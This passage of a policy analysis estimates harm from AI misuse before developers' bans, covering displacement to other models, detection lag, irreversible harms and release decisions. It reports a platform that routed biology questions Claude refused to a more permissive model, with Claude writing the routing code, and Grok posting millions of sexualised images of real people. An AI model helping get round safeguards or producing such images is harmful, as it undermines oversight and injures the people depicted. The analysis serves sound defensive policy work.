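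Bans still have some value because the operator loses time and money, and because they leave evidence that can expose the next account. For example, Anthropic linked the reseller in its orthopoxvirus case to a network of accounts it had already banned. This evidence helps less against hackers with a supply of stolen keys, who can return without opening an account.

### Moving to another model

A banned user can also move the misuse to another company's model, which is called *displacement*. The chikungunya platform automated the switch by sending a more permissive model the biology questions that Claude would refuse. The operator had presented this routing as a way to deal with excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code for it.

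A ban can prevent much less harm if attackers switch to another model. The invented romance scammers take $1,500 a day with the chatbot and would take $1,000 with hand-written messages. Suppose a ban keeps them off the chatbot, and they write by hand for three days before switching to another model that brings in $1,400 a day. Over 30 days, the ban saves victims $4,200. It would save them $15,000 if no other model helped the gang.

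The loss is rarely complete, because the alternatives are often worse or less convenient. The operator of the biology platform already had other companies' models and still worked to regain access to Claude, which suggests its customers valued the difference.

Hackers who are shut out already have alternatives good enough to do serious damage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed attacks by AI agents in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* in November 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had observed the rise since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

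The rise in attacks was recent. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The later rise doesn't prove that banned attackers moved to open models, since many may have used them from the start. But it does mean that a hacker who loses an account can switch to an open model.

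Unlike an open model on an attacker's own computer, resold access still passes through an AI company's servers, so the company can monitor requests and cut off the reseller. But it may struggle to tell the reseller's customers apart, and the attacker can move to another reseller.

Potential victims of hacking can protect themselves whichever model the attacker uses. The NCSC said the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness. It also judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). If so, many organisations would gain more from installing patches promptly than from faster bans by AI companies. However, these security measures don't protect people from romance scams.

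### When the danger does not depend on the model

Some people are dangerous even without access to a model. In 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who went on to carry out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. This doesn't establish that the chatbot contributed to the attack, or that anyone could have foreseen it from the conversations. But OpenAI had closed the account months earlier, so faster detection alone would not have prevented the deaths. After a ban, the developer no longer helps the person but also can't see what they do next. When a conversation suggests that someone may be about to hurt people, the developer has to decide whether to tell the police as well as whether to close the account.

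## Estimating the harm that gets through

An estimate of the harm done before an effective block has to count what an attacker does before the first ban and what the same attacker does after coming back. For a single operation, the sum is:

*H* = Σ (*n*ₜ × *s*ₜ × *h*ₜ) + *B*

- *H* is the total harm, in dollars, break-ins or whatever unit fits the case.
- *t* is the day, counted from the first harmful use. The sign Σ means adding up all the days until the first ban.
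- *n*ₜ is the number of attempts on day *t*.
- *s*ₜ is the share of those attempts that nothing stops, whether the developer's safeguards or the target's own defences.
- *h*ₜ is the average harm of a success, after subtracting any money that the victim gets back.
- *B* is the harm the attacker does after returning from a ban.

In the invented romance scam, *s* is zero until day 5. If the gang writes to 100 people a day from then on and 1% of them pay $1,500 each, the sum up to the ban is $10,500. *B* is the $9,000 the gang takes after it returns, so *H* is $19,500.

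Subtracting what the gang would have taken without the chatbot leaves the uplift. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the same three factors and subtract the same kind of baseline. They calculate a year's harm for each type of attack to set a common standard for deciding when a model has become dangerous, so their formula doesn't show how much harm a faster ban would prevent.

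*B* can easily exceed the harm before the first ban. If an attacker returns after each ban with probability *r* and does as much harm each time, the expected total harm is the harm before the first ban divided by 1 − *r*. The total is twice the harm before the first ban if *r* is 50%, and ten times if *r* is 90%.

### What a faster response saves

Suppose a developer cuts its detection lag from 28 days to 14 and bans each attacker on detection, and that banned attackers never return. The table shows the total harm from three invented attacks. Each starts by causing one unit of harm a day. That rate then stays the same in one attack, doubles every week in another, and halves every two days in the third.

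| Daily harm | 28-day lag | 14-day lag | 7-day lag | 1-day lag | Saved by cutting 28 days to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 28 | 14 | 7 | 1 | 50% |
| Doubles every week | 151 | 30 | 10 | 1.1 | 80% |
| Halves every two days | 2.89 | 2.86 | 2.63 | 0.85 | 0.8% |

If harm doubles every *k* days, the total after *L* days is (*k* / ln 2) × (2^(*L*/*k*) − 1). If it halves every *k* days, the total is (*k* / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*L*/*k*)). In the fading attack, half of all the harm occurs in the first two days, so most of it is done before a developer that needs a week can catch the attack.

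A scam crew with a fixed number of workers probably does harm at a fairly steady rate. When one gang's script or jailbreak spreads to others, harm can keep doubling until the gangs run out of new victims. The rate of harm falls over time when a thief takes the most valuable data first, or when potential victims install a patch.

Blocking at the point of use reduces *s* and leaves the lag unchanged. Halving *s* halves the harm in all three attacks, provided the attackers don't make more attempts. For the steady attack, halving the lag prevents the same amount of harm. For the growing attack, halving the lag prevents more, 80% of the harm compared with 50% for halving *s*. For the fading attack, halving *s* prevents more than 60 times as much harm as halving the lag. A developer that doesn't know how the harm is spread over time therefore can't tell whether to spend its next dollar on better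 blocking or on faster investigations.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) describes a programme in which agents look for and warn people who are losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams. In 2025 they notified 3,780 people, of whom 78% did not know they were being cheated. The FBI estimates that this saved them about $226 million, or some $60,000 each. One person was about to take $750,000 out of a retirement account. The estimate depends on a guess about what the victims would have done without a warning, but it suggests that much of the damage in these scams comes late, so even slow detection is worthwhile.

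The theft of login tokens for more than 40 companies was very different. It took 34 hours, so if the thefts came at an even pace, a defender would have had to intervene within 17 hours to protect half of the companies.

Anthropic's figures on distillation by the Chinese company Alibaba are detailed enough to test one of the patterns. Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Even at the peak rate, that many exchanges would have taken about 50 days, so the traffic lasted at least seven weeks. The average over the three months was about 1.6 million a day, more than half the peak. If the traffic had doubled every week throughout, the peak would have been about nine times the average. The traffic was therefore much closer to steady than to doubling weekly, and stopping it a week sooner would have prevented a substantial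 amount of copying. When Anthropic banned the first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group, so part of the total belongs in *B*.

### Fourteen break-ins in about a month

The hacktivist GTG-50029 broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and used stolen keys for a month. If all 14 break-ins happened in 28 days and each target counts as one attempt, then *n* is 1.5 attempts a day and *s* is one-third, which gives one break-in every two days on average.

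Shortening the lag to one week could have prevented almost all of the 14 break-ins or almost none, depending on how their pace changed over time. If they came at a steady pace, three or four would still have happened. If their rate doubled every week, only one would still have happened, and if it halved every two days, about 13 would have.

Anthropic does not give the dates of the break-ins, so outsiders can't tell which pattern is closest. The pace may have been uneven. The hacker used Claude to develop and test a previously undocumented way of creating an administrator account on websites that run WordPress, a popular publishing program. It worked against at least four victims, and those break-ins may have come in quick succession once the method was ready. The whole campaign may also have lasted longer than the month, since the hacker may have broken into some targets before or after relying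 on stolen keys.

Counting break-ins also treats them all as equally harmful, which they were not. If the hacker reached the campaign-management platform, with its 140,000 records, in the first week, a one-week lag would still have allowed much of the harm, even if it prevented most of the other break-ins. The formula also leaves out harm that can continue after a permanent ban. For example, the hacker corrupted one victim's backups, so restoring them would have infected the system again.

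### A second anchor from phishing

In the phishing study described earlier, Oest and colleagues measured the share of victims who visited the fake site before anyone detected it, which was about 63%. If the same were true of the hacktivist's campaign, about nine of the 14 break-ins would have come before detection and five afterwards.

But the 63% doesn't carry over directly to AI misuse, because it comes from sites imitating a single company and depends on how long detection takes compared with the length of the attack. The average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from first victim to last, and detection took nearly nine hours. If a misuse campaign did harm at a steady rate for a month, a developer that detected it after nine hours would let through only about 1% of the harm, while one that detected it on the last day would let through nearly all of it.

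On average, victims also arrived about 2.4 times as fast before detection as afterwards. Much of this drop may have happened because browser warnings and spam filters began to turn people away. Banning a chatbot account, by contrast, takes away the swindler's writing assistant but doesn't warn the people already replying to the messages.

### Why published cases can't simply be added up

Multiplying the harm in the average published case by the number of banned accounts gives an absurdly high total, because the published cases are exceptional. If each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 had led to 14 break-ins, there would have been about 160 million break-ins. Adding up only the published cases gives a total that is too low, because it leaves out all the ordinary scams that the developer stopped but didn't write about.

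A report's cut-off date can also make detection look faster than it is. An operation that began in June could appear in Anthropic's September report only if the company caught it by the end of August. A similar operation caught in December would be missing. Companies have also had the least time to find slow-to-detect cases of the newest kinds of misuse.

#### A few campaigns can dominate the total

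In the phishing data, the largest 10% of campaigns drew 89% of customer visits. Suppose harm from AI misuse is equally concentrated, and 1,000 operations do 1,000 units of harm in total. The largest 100 would do about 8.9 units each and the other 900 about 0.12 each. An auditor who examined ten operations at random would have a 35% chance of picking none of the large ones, and would then probably estimate the total at about 120 units. An estimate from a random sample can therefore be badly wrong unless the sample is big or deliberately includes the largest cases.

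Anthropic's hacking cases look similarly uneven. The hacktivist, the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 and the group with the two Chinese students together broke into or stole from at least 25 organisations, but a single breach of a software supplier exposed data from thousands of its customers.

#### The harm per success is poorly measured

The FBI received more than 3,600 complaints about ransomware in 2025, with reported losses of just over $32 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. The total normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and repair costs, and some victims don't report any losses, so the FBI calls it "artificially low".

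Recovered money, by contrast, lowers the estimate of harm. In 3,900 cases of fraudulent transfers, the FBI helped freeze $679 million, or 58% of the $1.16 billion that thieves tried to take. But the frozen money equaled only about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year, so it would be a mistake to reduce every fraud estimate by 58%.

#### Nobody knows how much AI adds

Experiments on fraud have found little uplift. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) scored 88.5% of the models' responses low on how directly a criminal could act on them. The testers made little effort to get around the safeguards and used only text conversations, so the result is weak evidence about what a determined attacker with AI agents could do. The study also measured how useful the models' information was, whereas the dating-app network needed help with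 constant writing more than it needed information.

Models of hacking suggest a larger effect. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine attack scenarios and estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm. All four factors contributed to the increase, so a developer that measured only the chance of success would miss part of it.

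Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the scenarios. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. So *n* and *h* in the harm formula are harder to estimate than *s*. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

When experts estimate uplift, small errors at each stage of an attack can also compound into a large error about the whole attack. Anterola and colleagues calculate a hacking attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage. If an attack has five stages and a 60% chance of getting through each one, it succeeds 8% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 80%, the attack succeeds 33% of the time.

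### Allowing for operations that nobody detected

Research on software flaws offers a way to estimate how many attacks go unnoticed. Bilge and Dumitras found 18 zero-days, only seven of which were already known to be zero-days. If their method was equally likely to find known and unknown cases, the true number was 18/7, or about 2.6, times the known number. Symantec's analysts had reported 43 zero-days over the same four years, which would imply a total of about 111.

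That assumption is doubtful, because the method could not find certain kinds of attack. The researchers say only that there were "perhaps more than twice as many" zero-day attacks as people had thought. Adding the 11 new discoveries to the 43 known cases gives a safer minimum, which is about a quarter higher than the known count.

If AI developers overlook operations at the same rate, the published number should also rise by a factor of 2.6. The 25 organisations in the three hacking cases above would become about 64. The effect on total harm depends on how the overlooked operations compare with the others:

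| Average harm of an undetected operation | Total harm, compared with detected operations alone |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of a detected one | 1.2 times |
| The same | 2.6 times |
| Ten times a detected one | 17 times |

Undetected operations may be smaller than detected ones, since large operations create more chances for someone to notice. But they last longer, because nobody bans them, and some are very large. Conficker, a worm that exploited one of the 11 newly recognised zero-days, infected about 370,000 machines and went undetected for more than two months.

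The factor may also be very different in other fields. Oest and colleagues looked back for suspicious addresses that nobody had reported and found that including them would have added only about 7% to the traffic in their phishing data. That search could find only sites that left traces on the company's servers, so 7% is probably too low, but it shows that 2.6 is not a general rule.

An AI developer could make its own estimate of the total number of misuse operations by comparing its detections with outside tips. Suppose outsiders report ten operations in a year, and the developer had already found six of them. If the ten are typical, the developer finds about 60% of all operations, and the true number is about 1.7 times the number it found. Anthropic has not said how many of the tips it received were about operations it already knew about.

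### Orders of magnitude

No AI developer appears to have published a total for the harm done before its bans. The nearest measured figure is the $893 million in losses reported to the FBI in AI-related complaints in 2025. According to iTnews, $632 million of this came from investment scams, about 7% of all reported losses to such scams. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

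This figure covers scams that used AI from any source, including models that no company supervises. It also includes everything the victims lost, even if the scammers would have taken most of it without AI. Some complaints might mention AI for another reason, such as a fake investment in an AI company.

Many fraud victims never report their losses. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) compares the estimated $150 billion with the $20.9 billion reported to the FBI, a ratio of about seven. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives $15.9 billion in reported scams and estimates of more than $500 billion a year, a ratio of at least 31 if both numbers cover the same people. If AI-related fraud is underreported to the same degree, its victims lost between $6 billion and $28 billion in 2025. Counting victims who don't realise that AI was involved would raise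 the total further.

For hacking, Anterola and colleagues estimate that AI adds about $68 billion a year in harm. They chose the main inputs themselves, as illustrations, so the figure is modelled, not measured. It is also too small to check against actual losses, because their estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage without AI is about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

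Their baseline includes spending on defence as well as losses, but leaves out stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations. For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too limited to support a numerical estimate.

The table combines these totals with the largest or clearest examples from the published cases.

| Type of misuse | Scale of single operations | Total harm from AI misuse | Part done before developers' blocks |
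|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | Hundreds to tens of thousands of people | About $1 billion in reported US losses in 2025, perhaps $6–28 billion with unreported ones; uplift unknown | Unknown |
| Hacking | A handful of organisations to thousands | Modelled at tens of billions of dollars a year; not measured | Unknown |
| Influence operations | Usually little visible audience; in one case, daily national broadcasts | Unknown | Unknown |
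| Surveillance | Thousands of people profiled; one platform covering 25 million SIM cards | Unknown | Unknown |
| Conventional weapons | One rocket test, apparently a failure | Unknown | Unknown |
| Biology | No reported injuries | Unknown | Unknown |

Harm that nobody has measured may still be large. Surveillance, for example, is known to cover a very large number of people, but nobody has published how many of them the authorities arrested or threatened as a result. In biology, the lack of reported injuries is reassuring about the past but is almost no help in estimating the chance of a rare catastrophe.

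The last column has no numbers because filling it in requires dates. Even a perfect total for AI-related fraud would not show how much of the money criminals took before a developer closed their accounts, how much they took after returning, or how much they took with models that nobody could switch off.

### The figures developers would need to publish

Three kinds of figure would make a real estimate possible:

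- **Time to detection.** Developers should publish the detection lag separately for fraud, hacking and other types of misuse. The median alone would hide the slowest cases, so they should also publish the time within which they detected 90% of the operations they found. Response time should be a separate figure.
- **Victims before the ban.** A count for each week would show whether the harm was steady, growing or fading. In the hacktivist's case, 14 dates would replace a range of one to 13 break-ins with an actual number. Where the developer can't count victims, it could publish the number of targets and say how many successes it confirmed.
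- **The rate of return.** This is the share of banned operations that investigators link to a new account within, say, 30 and 90 days. It would be a minimum, because some attackers return without being recognised. Developers should add how much harm the attackers did after returning, since someone who comes back for an hour matters less than someone who comes back for a month.

Two further figures would help correct for undetected misuse: the share of outside tips about operations the developer already knew about, and the amount of misuse reviewers found in a random sample of accounts.

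Developers can't always supply these numbers. The platform that gave life scientists access to Claude used a service that retained no data, so investigators may not be able to tell when the misuse began. In other cases, only a bank, a social network or the police can see the victims. Developers also have a good reason not to publish exact dates for every case, because an attacker could use them to work out which action led to detection. Publishing quarterly totals for each type of misuse would avoid most of that risk.

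## Which harms are too hard to undo to rely on later detection

After a developer bans an attacker, the victims still need a remedy for the harm already done. *Irreversible harm* is harm that available remedies can repair only slightly or not at all. The table ranks seven results of misuse from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Harm | What a remedy restores | How soon it must come | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
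| Stolen money | Often most of the sum | Within months for a refund; before the thief moves the money for a recovery | Banks where refund rules apply, otherwise the victim |
| Stolen passwords | Control of the account, but nothing the thief has already taken | Before the thief logs in | The account holder and the company |
| Leaked personal records | New card numbers, but not lost secrets | Before anyone copies them | Mostly the people exposed |
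| Sexual images made without consent | Some privacy from future viewers | Within hours | The person shown, who often has to find and report them |
| Death or injury | Health in some cases, never a life | Minutes to days | Victims, families and health services |
| A spreading pathogen | Protection for people not yet infected | Before it spreads widely | Everyone |
| Published model weights | Nothing, because nobody can recall the copies | Before publication | Whoever the copies are used against |

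Published weights come last because publishing them is so hard to undo, not because it does the most damage. Publishing a model injures nobody directly, but afterwards the developer can no longer stop people from misusing it.

### Refunds for stolen money

Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to refund most people tricked by fraudsters into sending a bank transfer. They must cover up to £85,000 per claim, but they may deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who took too little care. The sending and receiving companies each pay half.

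The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims with qualifying claims got back 88% of their losses in the first 18 months, a total of £316 million. Companies closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected only 3% because the victim hadn't taken enough care.

The 88% figure excludes losses that the rules don't cover. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, includes those losses and finds that refunds rose from 54% of losses to 65%. The rules exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, so the victim of a cryptocurrency investment scam may get nothing. Victims must also report the fraud within 13 months, and some investment scams take a long time to come to light. The regulator planned a formal consultation on the scheme for December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls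 by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

Refunding a fraud victim shifts the loss to the payment company. If the £316 million refunded was 88% of the qualifying losses, fraudsters took about £359 million. Victims bore £43 million of that, and payment companies bore the rest, minus anything they recovered from the criminals. Recovering money is much harder than refunding it. In the United States, the money the FBI helped freeze in 2025 equalled only about 3% of reported losses. Refunds also don't make up for victims' distress, shame and loss of trust in other people.

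Making companies pay gave them a reason to prevent fraud. Frontier Economics estimates that the monthly value of these scams was 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Companies spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. The fall was largest at the companies that previously had the most fraud. But the rules applied to every company at once, so there was no comparison group, and some fraud may have moved to payments that the rules exclude. The scheme doesn't charge AI developers whose chatbots write fraudsters' messages, so it gives them no similar reason to detect scams sooner.

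### Passwords and personal records

Password theft is largely reversible until the thief uses the password, because the victim can change it. In the phishing study described earlier, fraud occurred about five days on average after the victim visited the phishing page, which leaves time to secure the account. Once the thief has read the victim's email, changing the password only prevents further intrusions.

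Some personal records, such as a medical history, can't be replaced the way a bank replaces a card number. Even if the hacktivist GTG-50029's search service closes, an employer or a violent opponent who has already looked someone up will still know that person's politics. Compensation might help someone who loses a job as a result, but it can't make the information private again.

### The images Grok made in nine days

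Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini, and users flooded the account with requests to undress people in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before.

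Four groups estimated how many of the images were sexual:

- The Times used two AI models to sort 525,000 images and checked some of the results by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. It estimated that 65% were sexualised, or about three million images, including some 23,000 of children.
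- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers another sample of about 20,000 images. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them.
- The researcher Genevieve Oh examined a single day's posts and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

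These results agree fairly well. Oh's count comes to about 160,000 images a day, the Times's to 200,000 and the CCDH's to around 270,000. The CCDH included men and children and used a broad definition that covered swimwear.

None of these figures is a count of real people undressed without their consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the CCDH did not look at users' prompts, so its total includes people Grok invented. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from chance variation, before accounting for classification errors. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the number as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but it is a central estimate of sexualised images of children, not a minimum.

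X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January. On 14 January it stopped Grok's account on X from showing real people in revealing clothing, though Grok's separate app and website could still make sexual images.

The images were easy to detect because Grok was posting them publicly on its owner's own network, and most of the delay was in responding. Even if the response had taken only a day, Grok would already have posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women, at the average rate. Refusing the requests from the start would have prevented those images too, and it would have hindered legitimate users very little, since few people have a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph.

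### What removing an image achieves

Removing an image protects the person shown from people who haven't yet seen it. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated how illegal posts spread among about 10,000 accounts, using a network of real Twitter followers. When removal took nine hours or less on average, it prevented at least about 95% of the spread. With an average delay of one day, the number of people who saw illegal posts fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made almost no difference.

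The researchers also used platforms' reports to the European Union to estimate real removal delays for 2024. The average illegal post stayed up for about six days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. These averages cover everything from copyright violations to terrorism. TikTok also took about six days to remove intimate images shared without consent. The researchers left out X because its data looked suspicious.

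The simulation probably makes removal of sexual images look more effective than it is. A removed post disappears from every simulated feed, but a real viewer may have saved a copy. The simulated users are also no more eager to share illegal posts than other posts.

On 15 January, after the restrictions, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample of Grok images were still accessible on X. Even images from deleted posts remained available to anyone with the direct link.

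Since 19 May 2026, American law has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests legal pressure matters. Researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images of fictional people on X and reported them while posing as the people shown. X removed all 25 images reported as copyright violations within 25 hours, but none of the 25 reported under its own policy on non-consensual nudity during the three-week study.

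A deadline that starts when someone reports an image doesn't shorten the time before that report. Truong and colleagues think much of the delay they measured falls in that period, since most platforms say they usually act within a day of being told. Victims also have to search for the images, report them and start again when copies appear elsewhere.

Closing a whole website may only move the activity elsewhere. MrDeepfakes, a major site for fake pornography of real people, shut down in May 2025, a week after Congress passed the removal law. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared the number of fake pornography posts on three other forums with the number expected from trends in other pornography there. Posts rose above the expected level on all three. On one forum the rise began before the shutdown, so displaced users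 can't explain all of it. Better image generators could also have increased fake pornography without affecting the other genres. The study is still good evidence that the shutdown did not make the problem smaller.

The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in December 2026, is meant to prevent nudified images from being made at all. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or better enforcement of its existing ones, and treats the European Commission's investigation of Grok as a test of which of the two it needed.

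### Death, disease and published weights

Doctors can treat some injuries if they reach the patient in time. When someone dies, a court can award the family money, which may help them stay in their home but can't undo the death.

A pathogen keeps doing harm after the attacker stops. If infections double every four days, a two-week delay leads to about eleven times as many. Even a late response can help people who haven't caught the disease a great deal, because a vaccine or quarantine can still protect them.

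A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the controls described earlier, including the chance to detect work on weapons of mass destruction, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that small teams with a model's weights can cheaply remove its built-in safeguards. Limiting the first release to trusted people may not help for long. Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model on request, and somebody leaked it online a week later.

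Publication also has benefits, including innovation, outside scrutiny of models and a wider distribution of power, as Bernardi and colleagues note. But a developer that finds the harms outweigh these benefits can only decline to publish the next model.

### Why irreversibility is a reason to wait

In the 1970s, economists used the example of wild land to work out the value of keeping a decision open. Someone who preserves a forest can still clear it for farming next year, but clearing it can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, showed that when the future benefits are uncertain and the decision-maker will learn more about them, preserving the forest for now is worth more than an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits would suggest. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis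 and the Environment* calls this extra value *quasi-option value*, the gain from waiting for information before doing something irreversible.

The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. Suppose a model brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that it also enables misuse causing damage of 80 per period. The developer finds out after the first period whether it does. The developer can release the model now or start with a restricted trial, which does no harm, brings no benefit and is just as informative.

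| Decision | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, and damage stops on withdrawal | 10 − (10% × 80) = 2 | 90% × 10 = 9 | 11 |
| Release now, and damage continues after withdrawal | 2 | 9 − (10% × 80) = 1 | 3 |
| Restricted trial first | 0 | 90% × 10 = 9 | 9 |

If withdrawal ends the damage, releasing and watching is the better policy, by 11 to 9. If the damage continues, the trial is better, by 9 to 3. The chance of harm and its size in each period are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from whether the developer can stop the damage. (If withdrawal achieved nothing at all, the developer could leave the model running and collect the second period's benefit anyway, which would raise the 3 to 4.)

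Many harms fall between the two cases. If a share *c* of the damage continues after withdrawal, immediate release is worth 11 − 8*c*. The trial is better when *c* exceeds one-quarter. A developer can therefore have a good reason to wait even if it believes a harm is partly reversible.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis could miss this because it would leave out the option of releasing the model later. It would compare releasing the model now, worth 3 in the bad case, with never releasing it, worth nothing, and would favor release.

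Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that postponing a decision has option value only if waiting brings new information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that in the original analysis this information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Defenders of early release think that learning about AI misuse does depend on release, because wide use reveals misuse that a small trial would miss.

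The example can account for their objection. Suppose the trial reveals the truth with probability *q*. Otherwise, the developer releases the model in period two, still without knowing the truth, for an expected benefit of 2. The trial is then worth 9*q* + 2(1 − *q*). If damage continues after withdrawal, the trial is still better than immediate release whenever *q* is above one in seven. If damage stops on withdrawal, immediate release is better even when the trial is certain to reveal the truth. The objection is therefore strong for reversible harms but much weaker for irreversible ones.

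Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where delaying action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Likewise, if a model would help doctors find a treatment, some patients may die during the trial. The example leaves out those deaths, which the developer would have to count as a harm of waiting. The theory also applies less generally to choices of degree, such as how many users to admit, than to all-or-nothing choices.

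### A test for when later detection is not enough

The test compares the lasting harm that misuse could do before an effective block with the harm that society can tolerate. Detect-then-block is insufficient when

(1 − *R*) × *H* > *T*

where *H* is the most harm that the misuse could credibly do before the block, *R* is the share of it that a remedy would restore, and *T* is the most lasting harm that is tolerable. Four things determine the result:

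- **Severity** is how much harm each success does. It raises *H*.
- **Speed** is how quickly successes follow one another. It determines how much of the harm fits into the detection lag and response time.
- **Warning** is the time between the first recognisable misuse and the first damage. It lowers *H* if investigators can act on what they see.
- **Remedy** is what victims can get back, which is *R*.

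In the invented romance scam, *H* is $19,500. If the victims got back 88% of that, the rate for qualifying claims in Britain, their lasting loss would be $2,340. Many people would accept a few losses of that size in return for a widely available chatbot. If the gang told victims to pay through a cryptocurrency exchange and nobody refunded them, the lasting loss would be the full $19,500.

Applied to the seven harms, the test gives these results:

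- **Stolen money** usually passes where refunds are reliable. It fails when a scam can take someone's life savings and no bank has to repay them.
- **Stolen passwords** pass if the company learns of the theft before the thief logs in and knows which accounts to secure.
- **Leaked records** fail if an intruder can copy large amounts of sensitive information within hours, as some of the hackers in Anthropic's cases did.
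- **Sexual images** fail. Misuse can produce them by the hundred thousand in a day, and removal restores little.
- **Death and injury** fail if an attack could kill people before a block. An attack that requires months of recognisable preparation may pass.
- **A spreading pathogen** fails. The preparation can take months, but a developer can't count on recognising it, as Anthropic's biology cases showed.
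- **Published weights** fail if the model could do intolerable harm, because no later block exists. If the model can do little harm, *H* is small and publication passes.

If a harm fails the test, the developer needs a measure that works before the harm occurs, but it doesn't have to withhold the whole model. For slower attacks, the developer could instead detect misuse soon enough to keep the harm below the limit.

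#### Many small harms

Sexual images show why a developer can't apply this test only to catastrophes. They fit OpenAI's criterion that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" well, but fall far short of its criterion for severity. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 1.8 million images the Times counted harmed somebody as much as losing $1,000. The total would be $1.8 billion, less than 1% of the $200 billion near the bottom of OpenAI's range for severe harm.

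A developer that prepared only for catastrophes would therefore leave these harms to later detection, even though no later response can undo them. Developers should set *T* for the total number of people harmed as well as for the worst single incident. The same applies to leaked records, where each person's loss may be small but 140,000 people can suffer it at once.

Adding up small harms could also justify too much blocking, since almost any popular tool does some lasting harm to somebody. For example, blocking all requests to edit pictures of people would stop someone from brightening a wedding photograph.

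### Making harms easier to undo

Society can change the result of the test by improving its defences and remedies. Bernardi and colleagues call this *adaptation* and divide it into three kinds of measure. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The company can *avoid* the attack by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It can *defend* against it by training staff and requiring a second person to approve access to sensitive files. It can *remedy* a theft if it has kept false documents among the real ones, because the thief won't know which to trust.

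In the test, avoidance and defence lower *H*, while remedies raise *R*. The British refund scheme did some of both by compensating victims and giving payment companies a reason to stop fraud.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that adaptation is more realistic than trying to contain dangerous abilities indefinitely. The first model with a new ability may need an enormous computing centre, but the cost of reproducing that ability then falls quickly. She estimates that a high-end gaming chip can often do the same job within a couple of years. Controls would therefore have to cover more and more people and would become less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments could limit, at great cost, partly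 because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

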